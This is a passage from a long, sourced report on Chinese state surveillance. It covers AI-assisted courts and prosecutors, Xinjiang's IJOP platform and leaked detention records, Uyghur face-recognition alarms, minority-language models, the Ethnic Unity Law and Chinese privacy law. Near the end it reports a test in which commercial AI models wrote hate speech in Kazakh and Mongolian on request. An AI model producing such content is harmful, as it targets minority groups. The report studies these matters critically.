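| Shenzhen courts | Drafting judgments for a judge to confirm | Announced in 2024 for civil and commercial cases; other cases planned |
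| Fujian prisons | Profiling prisoners with DeepSeek to predict trends | Under construction in March 2025 |
| Panyu Prison, Guangzhou | Looking for anger in prisoners' faces at roll call | Introduced, according to state media |

Only some of these systems use language models. The Zhangjiang and Panyu systems analyse images, and the Shanghai prosecutors' system predates the current generation of chatbots. Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, often to assess risks, dispatch officers or analyse data. China's "City Brains" are control centres that combine data on everything from rubbish collection to emergency calls. One of the best known is in Shanghai's Pudong district and had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, but the authorities there had not said how it uses language models. Ryan and colleagues conclude that generative AI is still at a fairly early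 stage in such centres and probably helps most with sorting large amounts of data.

The system for Shanghai prosecutors, known as the 206 System, is better documented because two academics gained inside access and used data from 2018 to 2021. They found that it drew on more than 50 variables when advising on arrest, bail and similar decisions. Some were obviously relevant, such as the severity of the alleged crime, but the system also considered a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but did not fully disclose its data, algorithms or accuracy.

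China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would only assist judges and never decide cases. Shanghai's newer case-handling model for prosecutors also leaves the decision to a human, but accepting the model's recommendation takes less work than rejecting it. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. A defendant has little chance of correcting a mistake later, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

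Other countries use similar tools. Brazilian courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs, Malaysia is expanding a system that recommends sentences, and some American courts have used software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend. Ryan and colleagues argue that no other country appears to use AI in legal proceedings on China's scale, and that China's courts are less able to correct the AI's mistakes because they answer to the Party.

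### What AI companies have seen

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has reported several cases of people in China asking its models to help with surveillance. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one banned user, probably connected to a government body, who asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of the movements of "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. Another asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would search X, Facebook and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Neither used ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the tools.

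OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on covert campaigns against critics of the Party. According to these reports, 300 people in one province worked on such campaigns, and teams there had tried Chinese language models and image-recognition software. The user also mentioned using AI for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI found real posts that matched some of the campaigns, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, but could not confirm the claim about the AI models. In June, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reported that more users, probably from China, had sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

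These cases are useful because the users presumably did not expect outsiders to read their drafts, but we can learn little from them about how common such tools are. OpenAI calls its 2025 findings a limited snapshot and thinks they reflect individuals using ChatGPT, not whole institutions. The company also has an interest in the subject, since it used the same report to promote what it calls "democratic AI".

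### Fragmented and oversold

NetAskari's *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters* calls the provincial police bureaus "notoriously fragmented", and no single national system watches everybody. Police projects put out to tender from 2015 to 2017 had already run into this problem. Academics cited by Human Rights Watch reported that other government agencies resisted handing over data, front-line officers collected incomplete information, records from different programmes did not match, and few officers had the skills to analyse them.

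Some of those faults may have eased since 2017, but the underlying division remains. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, finds that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the security bureaucracy. It calls AI "a workaround, not a restructuring", because AI gives the central leadership a better view of what local offices are doing but leaves those offices separate. It also warns that the push to use AI may create new vulnerabilities.

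Companies that sell police technology have a strong incentive to exaggerate what it can do. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reported that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Cameras cannot see motives, even if they can measure a pulse. Police bureaus also benefit from such claims, because they can show their superiors that they are following national AI policy, and because people may behave more cautiously if they believe the police see everything.

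### Does the technology reduce protest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. The four economists used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and combined these with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make face-recognition AI.

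The study first compared police purchases of face-recognition AI in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, before and after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests police were reacting to it.

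Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder or rain, affects whether a protest happens in a given place, but it is unlikely to affect police budgets in other ways. When the economists used only the differences in unrest that were due to weather, they found a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

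The effect of these purchases was harder to measure, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. The economists found that weather that usually favours protest had less effect where police already owned more face-recognition AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Neither did AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local governments that like new technology.

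This evidence is serious but not conclusive. Nobody controls the weather, but the police chose where to buy AI, and those places may have changed in other ways that the economists could not measure. The estimate for AI alone is also imprecise: in two of the four versions, it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The contracts show what police bought but not how they used it, and the data end before police began adopting language models. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

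They also found that police spending helped the industry grow. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export.

The study concerns face recognition, so it does not show that police can predict who will protest. But Noam Yuchtman, one of the four economists, told Mozur and colleagues that a system that often sends officers to people's doors can discourage unrest even if its predictions are poor. In the example above, visits to the 9,999 innocent people would waste police time if the only aim were to find the 100 threats, but they may be useful if the police also want to make people afraid to protest.

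## How has AI been used to monitor Uyghurs and other minorities?

In Xinjiang, police collected data on every resident, not just those on lists of key persons. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) used this data to flag people for officials to investigate. Officials then sent many of those people to the region's camps, including 15,683 in one week of June 2017, by the authorities' own count.

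Much of the software was simpler than the phrase "AI surveillance" suggests. Machine learning probably mattered most in the cameras, which could match faces and, in some products, predict whether a person was Uyghur. More recently, the state has backed language models that process text and speech in minority languages. Since July 2026, the Ethnic Unity Law has given officials new reasons to use them.

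### What the IJOP collected

Police and other officials used a phone app to exchange information with the IJOP. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines a version of that app from November 2017. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app and reconstructed many of its screens. The app is strong evidence of what officials had to ask and report, because its developers wrote the forms for officials, not for a foreign audience. It is weaker evidence about the central system, which Human Rights Watch calls largely a black box, because the researchers had no password and never connected to the system's servers.

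China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform through a subsidiary. Procurement documents list its data sources as street cameras, checkpoints, visitor registers at schools and housing compounds, and devices that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. The app's code revealed other sources, including parcel deliveries, electricity use and petrol purchases. From July 2016, drivers at some petrol stations had to swipe an identity card before filling up, so the system could detect when the buyer was not the car's registered owner. Some checkpoints had gates that secretly collected identifying numbers from people's phones.

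Officials gathered the rest in person. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly. The app had forms for recording height, blood type, bank accounts, relatives' phone numbers and religious status. In a related campaign, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. Local governments in Xinjiang told officials to collect data for the IJOP from "everyone in every household", so this was almost certainly mass surveillance.

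### Which acts looked suspicious?

The code lists 36 "person types" for officials to watch. A few have an obvious link to security, such as people who know how to make explosives, but many describe ordinary life. They include people who have given up their smartphones, seldom use the front door, have more children than the rules allow, or collect money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The list also includes people whose electricity meter number is missing from home-visit records, so an official's clerical error could put a resident under suspicion.

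Officials also had to record whether a person used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Skype and iMessage. The system could also send an official to question someone because a relative had opened a new phone account or recently left the country.

Human Rights Watch found that most of these criteria mention neither ethnicity nor religion, but a neutral rule can still mainly affect one group. For example, Uyghurs are more likely than residents from China's Han majority to have relatives in Turkey or Central Asia. Officials could also enforce the same rule strictly against Uyghurs and ignore it for everyone else.

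### From an alert to a visit

If a household used much more electricity than usual, the IJOP sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone, with the resident's details, the dates and the meter readings. The official asked the resident for an explanation and picked an answer from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further, and the answer went back to the system. Missions about switched-off phones, borrowed cars and trips abroad worked in much the same way.

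When the system matched a face, identity card or phone at a checkpoint to someone it had flagged, the app could instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after leaving a detention centre, then set off an alarm on entering a shopping mall. The police told Alim to stay out of public places.

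Another witness, Aylin, was studying abroad when an official phoned her mother in Xinjiang and asked how long she had been using her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, and the official accused her of lying, saying it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally hung up, then bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

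Human Rights Watch changed witnesses' names and withheld locations to protect them, so outsiders cannot check such accounts. But the app had rules about phones registered to someone else and about contacts abroad, and in May 2018, a year before Human Rights Watch published those rules, Aylin described her mother's arrest.

Detention did not depend only on the software. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that there were too many alerts to investigate properly. Officials would ask a villager a leading question, such as whether he had been working in the fields, and enter the harmless answer, which could clear someone the software had flagged. The same official said that arrest quotas led them to detain people for being drunk or lazy and then call them extremists, so people could be sent to camps without being flagged by any software.

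### One week in June 2017

In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the "China Cables", leaked documents that it received through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. They include a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about the IJOP. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) translates the bulletin that covers the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

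| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Share of those flagged | Criminally detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% | None listed |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% | 542 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% | 85 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% | 79 |
| Total given in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64% | 706 |

The four figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the bulletin's total. The difference is probably a writing or translation error and is too small to matter. The figures for "education and training" add up correctly.

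Officials sent 22 people to the camps for every one they treated as a criminal suspect. They placed about 2,100 more under preventive surveillance and classed another 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained", which suggests that they regarded detention as the normal result of being flagged. Public employees whose cases broke no rules could avoid these measures by clearing the matter up with their employer and signing a written guarantee.

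The prefecture of Hotan sent three-quarters of its flagged residents to the camps, while Kizilsu prefecture sent just over a quarter. Local officials probably had a good deal of discretion, although the software may instead have flagged different sorts of people in each place.

Multiplying this week's figures by 52 would not give a reliable annual total. The batch may have been unusually large, because on 19 June, the first day of that week, Xinjiang's security chief, Zhu Hailun, told the regional authorities to send data to the prefectures. But the bulletin leaves out the rest of Xinjiang, including the capital, Urumqi.

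If authentic, the bulletin is the best evidence that IJOP flags led to mass detention. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the files matched official templates completely. Mulvenon worked for a contractor to US government agencies, so sceptics may want other evidence. According to ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation*, former detainees also corroborated what the documents describe.

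### Who was on the Aksu List?

Unlike the bulletin, which gives totals, a second leaked document gives a short reason for each person's detention. It is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from part of Aksu prefecture. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, gave it to Human Rights Watch in 2020. Radio Free Asia's *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention* dates the leak to late 2018.

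The file is probably genuine. When Human Rights Watch checked it, Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives, and two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official Chinese blacklist. One detainee, "Ms. T", was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers rang that number, her sister answered. They found no verdicts for 20 people whom the file described as convicted criminals, but China's public database of verdicts is far from complete.

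The reasons for detention closely resemble the rules in the app. Officials detained people for repeatedly switching off their phones, using foreign software and travelling without telling the authorities. They detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. A woman was on the list because, in 2013, she had gone to Kashgar once and spent one night in Hotan. Officials also considered some people untrustworthy partly because they were young.

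The list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for detention in about a tenth of cases, with no allegation that any of these detainees had committed, plotted or incited violence. Around four in five of them were listed because of someone else, usually a relative who had downloaded or shared forbidden material.

The list also suggests that officials did not apply neutral rules equally to all ethnic groups. About 80% of residents in that part of Aksu are Uyghur, so a selection of 2,000 people that ignored ethnicity should have included roughly 400 people from other groups. Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. Differences in religion and family ties might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

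### How much of this was AI?

Accounts differ on how advanced the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is. Mulvenon described it to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists as a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgement. Human Rights Watch found that much of it appeared to run on simple "if a, then b" rules, and could not tell how far the central system used more advanced methods.

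The leaked bulletins mostly describe work that an ordinary database could do. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) reports that 4,122 people had opened and closed an account at least three times on the same identity card. ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* describes a search that found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

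Bulletin No. 14 describes a slightly more elaborate system, in which the platform attached tags to people and officials were to choose between camp, criminal detention, questioning and monitoring according to the tags' "weight". Several tags together raised a person's risk level. This resembles a points system, which may or may not have involved machine learning. None of these documents shows a trained model deciding whom to detain, though the central system could have contained one that they don't reveal.

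Checkpoints used AI for face recognition, but the equipment was less reliable than its reputation suggested. GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019) cites the China scholar James Leibold, who found that Xinjiang's human and machine systems did not always work well together and that the harsh desert climate wore out the equipment.

The IJOP's simple rules make officials more responsible, because someone had to decide that not using the front door was suspicious. They also make the system poor evidence against Xi's promise to keep AI under human control, since humans wrote the rules and chose the punishments.

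### Software that recognises Uyghur faces

Ethnicity recognition sorts people into groups by appearance, so it can alert the police to a Uyghur whose name they do not know and who has done nothing wrong. Ordinary face recognition, by contrast, identifies individuals.

Several Chinese companies have offered technology for identifying Uyghurs and other minorities. GISWatch reports that CloudWalk advertised software that it said could recognise "sensitive" groups. Hikvision's products included an option to identify minorities, which the company reportedly phased out in 2018. Researchers at a university in Xinjiang also studied the facial features of ethnic groups. Cities on China's east coast reportedly used facial recognition cameras to look for Uyghurs, and in April 2019 the New York Times reported that police in Sanmenxia, in central China, had screened faces 500,000 times in one month to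 check whether they were Uyghur.

ICIJ's *Uighur repression turbocharged by technology, confidential documents show* names Huawei and Megvii among the companies whose technology has contributed to surveillance in Xinjiang. A Huawei test report shows that the two companies tested Megvii's face-recognition software on Huawei's equipment in 2018, and that a "Uyghur alarm" was among the functions that passed. IPVM, an American research firm covering the surveillance industry, found the report on Huawei's website, and IPVM and the Washington Post made it public in December 2020.

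Huawei replied that the Uyghur alarm had only been tested, never used in the real world, and that the company supplied general-purpose products. Megvii said that it did not design its systems to target or label ethnic groups. Huawei may be right that the alarm was never used, since a test report cannot prove that police ever switched it on. Megvii's reply is harder to accept, because an alarm for Uyghurs has to label people as Uyghur to work.

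Using cameras to pick out Uyghurs would be discriminatory even if the software never made a mistake. It does make mistakes, especially when sorting people by ethnic group. In a city where one resident in a thousand is Uyghur, a camera that wrongly flagged 1% of the other residents would raise about ten false alarms for each Uyghur it found.

### What Beijing denies

When the China Cables appeared, the Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news" and gave its own account of Xinjiang. ICIJ published the embassy's statement at length, so readers can compare its claims with the documents.

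| The embassy's claim in 2019 | Evidence on the point | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| There are no detention camps, only training centres | The camp manual orders double-locked dormitory doors, guard posts and measures to "prevent escapes" | Leaked file |
| Trainees' personal freedom is fully guaranteed, and they can go home regularly | The manual allows them to leave only for illness or other special circumstances, under escort | Leaked file, supported by former detainees |
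| The measures have nothing to do with eradicating religious groups, and religious freedom is respected | The Aksu List gives studying the Quran, veils and long beards as reasons for detention | A separate leaked file |
| No such documents or orders exist | Specialists judged the documents authentic | Expert opinion |
| There had been no terrorist incident for three years | The government controls information about violence in Xinjiang, so outsiders cannot check | None either way |

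Beijing's earlier denials and secrecy about the camps make its later denials less persuasive. It tried to keep the camps secret until October 2018, when Xinjiang's governor acknowledged what he called vocational training institutions. By then, satellite images and witnesses had made secrecy impossible.

The leaks also support one another. If Radio Free Asia's date is correct, the Aksu List left Xinjiang in 2018, before Human Rights Watch published the app's rules in May 2019, so anyone forging the list would have had to guess those rules in some detail.

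The embassy was right that Xinjiang had seen serious violence. Rioting in Urumqi in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han, and Uyghurs later carried out attacks that killed dozens in several Chinese cities. Whether this violence could justify the response is partly a legal question, but it does not explain why officials detained people they had not accused of any violence.

### What did the UN human rights office conclude?

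The UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang, published on 31 August 2022, found that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". Crimes against humanity are grave acts, such as imprisonment or torture, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

The word "may" is important because the office is not a court and did not find any official guilty. It also did not accuse China of genocide, although the US government had done so in January 2021. Advocacy groups often go further. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *China* (2026) refers to "possible crimes against humanity and genocide".

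China published a long reply alongside the assessment, dismissing it as the product of disinformation and lies by anti-China forces. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the findings. The vote was a diplomatic success for Beijing, but the council did not rule on whether the findings were accurate.

### Is the IJOP still running?

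The bulletins date from June 2017, the app from November 2017 and the Aksu List from late 2018, so none of them shows what the police were doing in 2025 or 2026.

The latest detailed evidence shows the system growing. Government reports from 2018 and 2019 describe officials using IJOP data to screen applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. In one county, they used it to choose "politically reliable" people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 records that CETC built an IJOP outside Xinjiang, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million). Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. The document is good evidence that the system was purchased, but Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police used it.

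In December 2019, Xinjiang's governor said that everyone in the training centres had "graduated". But CECC's *Draft Ethnic Unity Law* (2025), from a US commission on China made up of legislators and officials, alleges that the authorities continue mass detentions of Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Even if this is true, the IJOP may no longer select the detainees. The police may have kept the platform, replaced it or merged it into another system, but they are unlikely to have deleted the data.

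China joined the UNESCO recommendation against mass surveillance in November 2021 and wrote its own clause against ethnic bias in AI in 2023. The strongest evidence on Xinjiang is older than both promises. It shows what the authorities were willing to do, but showing that China broke these promises would require evidence that they carried on afterwards. There is some sign that they wanted to, since one of the ChatGPT users OpenAI reported in 2025 sought help with a plan to track the travel of people linked to Uyghurs.

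### Language models for minority languages

Censors and police officers who know only Mandarin cannot understand voice messages in Uyghur. Human translators are expensive, and software companies have little commercial reason to build good models for small language groups. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were too weak to monitor these groups' languages effectively.

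The state is therefore paying for the work itself. According to Ryan and colleagues, it is developing, and in some cases already testing, systems meant to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, audio and video. Their stated purpose is to help the state monitor and control communication in those languages. China also wants to use the technology on speakers of these languages in countries in its Belt and Road investment programme.

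China's education ministry set up a laboratory for this kind of work at Minzu University in Beijing. Turkistan Times reports that, according to the laboratory's website, its purpose is to "maintain national stability and ethnic unity". The laboratory's name refers to language analysis and "security governance".

The evidence of repression is the purpose that Chinese institutions have stated for their Uyghur-language models, which they had no obvious reason to make sound worse than it was. Building such a model is not evidence in itself, because it could also translate a doctor's instructions or help a child read, and speakers of neglected languages often complain that technology doesn't support them. It is less clear how well the systems work, and police may never use a government project that is still in testing.

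### The Ethnic Unity Law

The Ethnic Unity Law took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies throughout China, which officially recognises 55 ethnic minorities. The Straits Times' *China's new ethnic unity law legalising cultural 'erasure', minorities warn at UN* (2026) describes its aim as a "shared" national identity. McCarthy's *China tells its ethnic minorities to integrate or face consequences* (2026) describes it as turning Xi's existing policy into law. Schools must teach mainly in Mandarin, and parents may not instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. On paper, the law also applies to foreigners abroad.

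Article 31 of the Ethnic Unity Law is one of the two articles that matter most for surveillance. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, explain that it names AI and includes a duty to delete and report content. The article builds on rules that have required online platforms to police material that "undermines ethnic unity" since March 2020.

Article 52 can encourage the use of AI without mentioning it. It requires local governments and state bodies to complete their alert and reporting systems for ethnic affairs and to improve the "early warning" of "major risks and hazards". A bomb plot would qualify, and parents organising against Mandarin-only lessons might too. The IJOP grew out of a security campaign in Xinjiang, whereas Article 52 gives officials throughout China a legal duty to look for ethnic trouble before it happens. The law does not require them to copy Xinjiang's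 methods, and a local government could comply with a telephone line and a few reports.

Beijing says that China's ethnic unity law builds a sense of "national community", according to Wei (2026), in *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation*. The EU and the United States have criticised the law, and Tibetan and Uyghur representatives urged governments at a UN meeting in June to press for its repeal. Amnesty International's *New 'ethnic unity' law set to entrench assimilation of minority groups* (2026) argues that "unity" here means political alignment with the Party. In *China's 'Ethnic Unity' Law is Already Harming Uyghurs*, the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which campaigns against Beijing's policy, points to videos of workers replacing Uyghur street signs with Chinese ones, though the videos do not show that the new law was the cause.

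In April 2026, before the law took effect, eight UN special rapporteurs wrote to Beijing about its possible effects on human rights. Special rapporteurs are independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, so their letter is not a UN ruling. Lopez and Ottinger consider it one of the most thorough assessments of the law, but note that none of its concerns mention AI. The experts may have seen more immediate threats in the rules on schools and families.

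AI may not yet be good enough to enforce the law. When Lopez, an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, asked AI models to write hate speech in minority languages, including Kazakh and Mongolian, they did. Lopez and Ottinger conclude that the law requires more policing than the technology can do, and that the state's progress with minority languages has not reached commercial models.

The tests fit what Ryan and colleagues found about commercial models, but they measure something slightly different. A model that fails to refuse a request in Kazakh might still recognise hate speech in someone else's Kazakh message, and police may have better tools than the public. Weak models would not necessarily protect minorities from surveillance either. An official who has to report "risks" under Article 52 but cannot read Mongolian may rely on a bad translation, and could then suspect a Mongolian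 speaker of saying something they never said.

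## Do Chinese law and official doctrine remove the contradiction?

China's modern privacy law applies to the police, but its exceptions allow most of what they do, and citizens have little chance of enforcing the limits that remain. Beijing therefore defends itself mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a government respects its people's rights by keeping them safe and making them better off. This explains much of the apparent contradiction, because Chinese officials often mean something different from what foreign listeners hear. It does much less to explain promises that mention mass surveillance or ethnic bias by name.

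### What the privacy law asks of the police

The National People's Congress's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) took effect in November 2021, the same month China joined the UNESCO recommendation. Article 33 extends the law to "state organs", which include the police. Under Article 34, they may handle personal information only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require.

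Those duties are broad enough that a police bureau with a duty to maintain stability could argue that it needs a list of everyone who has ever petitioned.

Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only when they are needed for public security, and requires a prominent sign. Operators may use the images only for public security unless the people filmed consent to another use. This would stop a shopping centre from selling its footage to advertisers, but it hardly limits the police, whose job is public security. *FRT Regulation in China* (Lee and Zhou, 2025), a study of facial recognition technology, argues that the article gave the government's camera networks a legal basis and that "public security" seems to have no limit.

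Suppose a petitioner suspects the police have listed her as a key person. The police did not need her consent, because Article 13 waives it for official duties. Article 35 requires them to tell her they are using her data, unless the law requires secrecy or telling her would hinder their work. If she asks for a copy of her file, Article 45 lets them refuse on the same grounds. She can sue over a refusal under Article 50, but a judge could well find that she had no right to the file.

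Article 24 looks more promising because it lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and reject a decision that a computer made alone. But the petitioner would first have to learn about the decision, and the police could reply that an officer made it.

The law treats data on faces, religion and movements as "sensitive", a category that includes much of what the IJOP collected in 2017. Companies generally need separate consent to use such data, but officials do not if their duties require its use.

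The penalties are also very different. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, reproduces the official English text of the relevant articles.

| | A company | A police bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to use face data | Usually needs it | Does not need it for official duties |
| Telling people about the use | Must do so, with few exceptions | May stay silent if telling them would hinder its work |
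| Penalty for breaking the law | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover in serious cases | An order to correct the fault, and discipline for the officials responsible |
| Who imposes it | Data protection regulators | A higher state body or a data protection regulator |

Lawyers disagree about whether a victim could also claim damages from the police. Lee and Zhou think officials face only administrative liability. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), written when the law was still a draft, argued that people should be able to sue government agencies for compensation. It also pointed out that China's top court had added privacy disputes to its list of civil cases but not to its list of cases against the government. Chinese courts are reluctant to judge national security matters, and legal challenges to government agencies seldom succeed.

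### The 2025 rules on cameras and faces

China added more detailed rules in 2025, when the State Council's regulations on public-security video systems took effect on 1 April. They ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories and toilets, and set a maximum fine of 20,000 yuan (about $2,760), according to *China; Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information* (2025) by Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress. Whoever runs a public camera system must register it with the police, record who looks at the footage and why, and keep the footage for at least 30 days, then delete it once it has served its purpose.

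Under Article 20, police and other state bodies may view and obtain footage to investigate cases, handle emergencies or carry out other legal duties. They must not obtain more than the task requires, but the regulations do not require them to get a judge's approval first. The police also inspect the camera systems, handle reports of illegal cameras and supervise their own officers. Citizens may report an officer who abuses the system, and the officer's superiors can then discipline the officer or, if the abuse is a crime, refer the case for prosecution.

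The regulations contain no rule about running face recognition on the footage. A camera installed to deter thieves could therefore also alert the police when a petitioner walks past, unless another law forbids it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued separate rules for face recognition, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations must assess the effects on privacy before using the technology, and register once they hold facial data on 100,000 people. They may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work.

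That last protection, the right to an alternative, helps people when a bank or landlord asks them to look into a camera. The measures call this identity verification, which compares one face with one stored record. Police searching a crowd for a fugitive compare each face with many records, which the measures define separately. The right to an alternative does not cover these searches, and extending it to them would make little sense because a fugitive would always choose the alternative.

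The measures do not exempt the police by name, but other laws can override the duties to inform people, keep face data on the device that collected it and offer an alternative to face recognition. The measures fully exempt only research and algorithm training. A laboratory that trained software to tell Uyghur faces from Han faces would apparently fall outside them, although the privacy law would still apply.

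### Who can refuse a camera?

Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park in April 2019. The park took his fingerprints and photograph. In October it switched from fingerprints to face recognition and told him he could not enter without registering his face, so he sued.

China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) reports two rulings against the park. In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to delete his photograph, because it had never told him that it would use the picture for face recognition. On 9 April 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well, because it no longer had any use for them. *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case* (Ma, 2021) reports that the park also had to pay him 1,038 yuan ($158).

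Guo also argued that the park's use of face recognition was illegal in itself, but the judges ruled only on his contract with the park, according to Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*. They did not consider whether the park could turn away other visitors who refused face scans, the South China Morning Post reported. The national measures of 2025 have since largely settled that question in the visitors' favour.

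Protection against companies has also grown in other ways. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court restricted face recognition in hotels, shopping centres and airports, though only in civil cases and with an exception for public security. In April 2025 alone, the authorities named 67 apps for mishandling personal data and fined a technology company in Henan 100,000 yuan, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). Biometric Update reports that a court jailed a defendant for 37 months for breaking into 193 home surveillance cameras.

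Another law professor, Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua University, challenged a public body. In 2019 Beijing's metro authority announced plans to use face recognition to sort passengers for security checks. Lao objected that the authority had held no public hearing and was treating every passenger as a potential criminal. The authority postponed the plan for nearly two years, then introduced the system in several stations in 2022 as a voluntary express lane. Lao's protest may have helped make it voluntary, but it did not stop the system, and the social media platform Weibo suspended her account, as Lee and Zhou recount.

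The state's demands can override a citizen's protection against a company. For example, several local governments have required hotels to scan guests' faces and check them against a police database. A guest in Hunan who refuses the scan may be unable to find a hotel room.

The authorities do sometimes restrain police and local officials. In 2019 an office of the national legislature declared that local rules letting traffic police search drivers' phones were unlawful because they violated the privacy of correspondence. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou restricted the movements of 1,317 people by turning their Covid health codes red, to stop them travelling to the city to protest about frozen bank deposits. After a public outcry, the authorities punished the officials responsible.

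In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) uses such cases to explain why a surveillance state would want a privacy law. Chinese citizens were angry about data leaks, intrusive apps and abuses by local officials. By punishing the culprits, the central leadership could present itself as the people's protector and soften criticism of its own surveillance. Jia concludes that China's leaders passed privacy laws partly to preserve the surveillance state. If so, they sincerely want to stop the abuses the laws target, but those abuses do not include their own surveillance programmes.

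### Beijing's case in its own terms

When Chinese officials defend police surveillance, they usually start with the meaning of "the people" rather than with exceptions in a privacy law. In Chinese human rights policy, "people-centred" usually translates *yi renmin wei zhongxin* (以人民为中心), where *renmin* is the people as a political body whose interests the Party claims to represent. In Xi's AI speeches, the same English term translates *yi ren wei ben*, where *ren* can mean a person, people in general or humanity.

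"The people" in this political sense need not include everyone. In a 1957 speech, Mao Zedong counted all who supported building socialism as the people, and those who resisted it as enemies. Today's officials are seldom so blunt, but they distinguish ordinary believers from extremists and loyal citizens from separatists. They can then treat someone they consider an extremist or separatist as a danger from which the people need protection.

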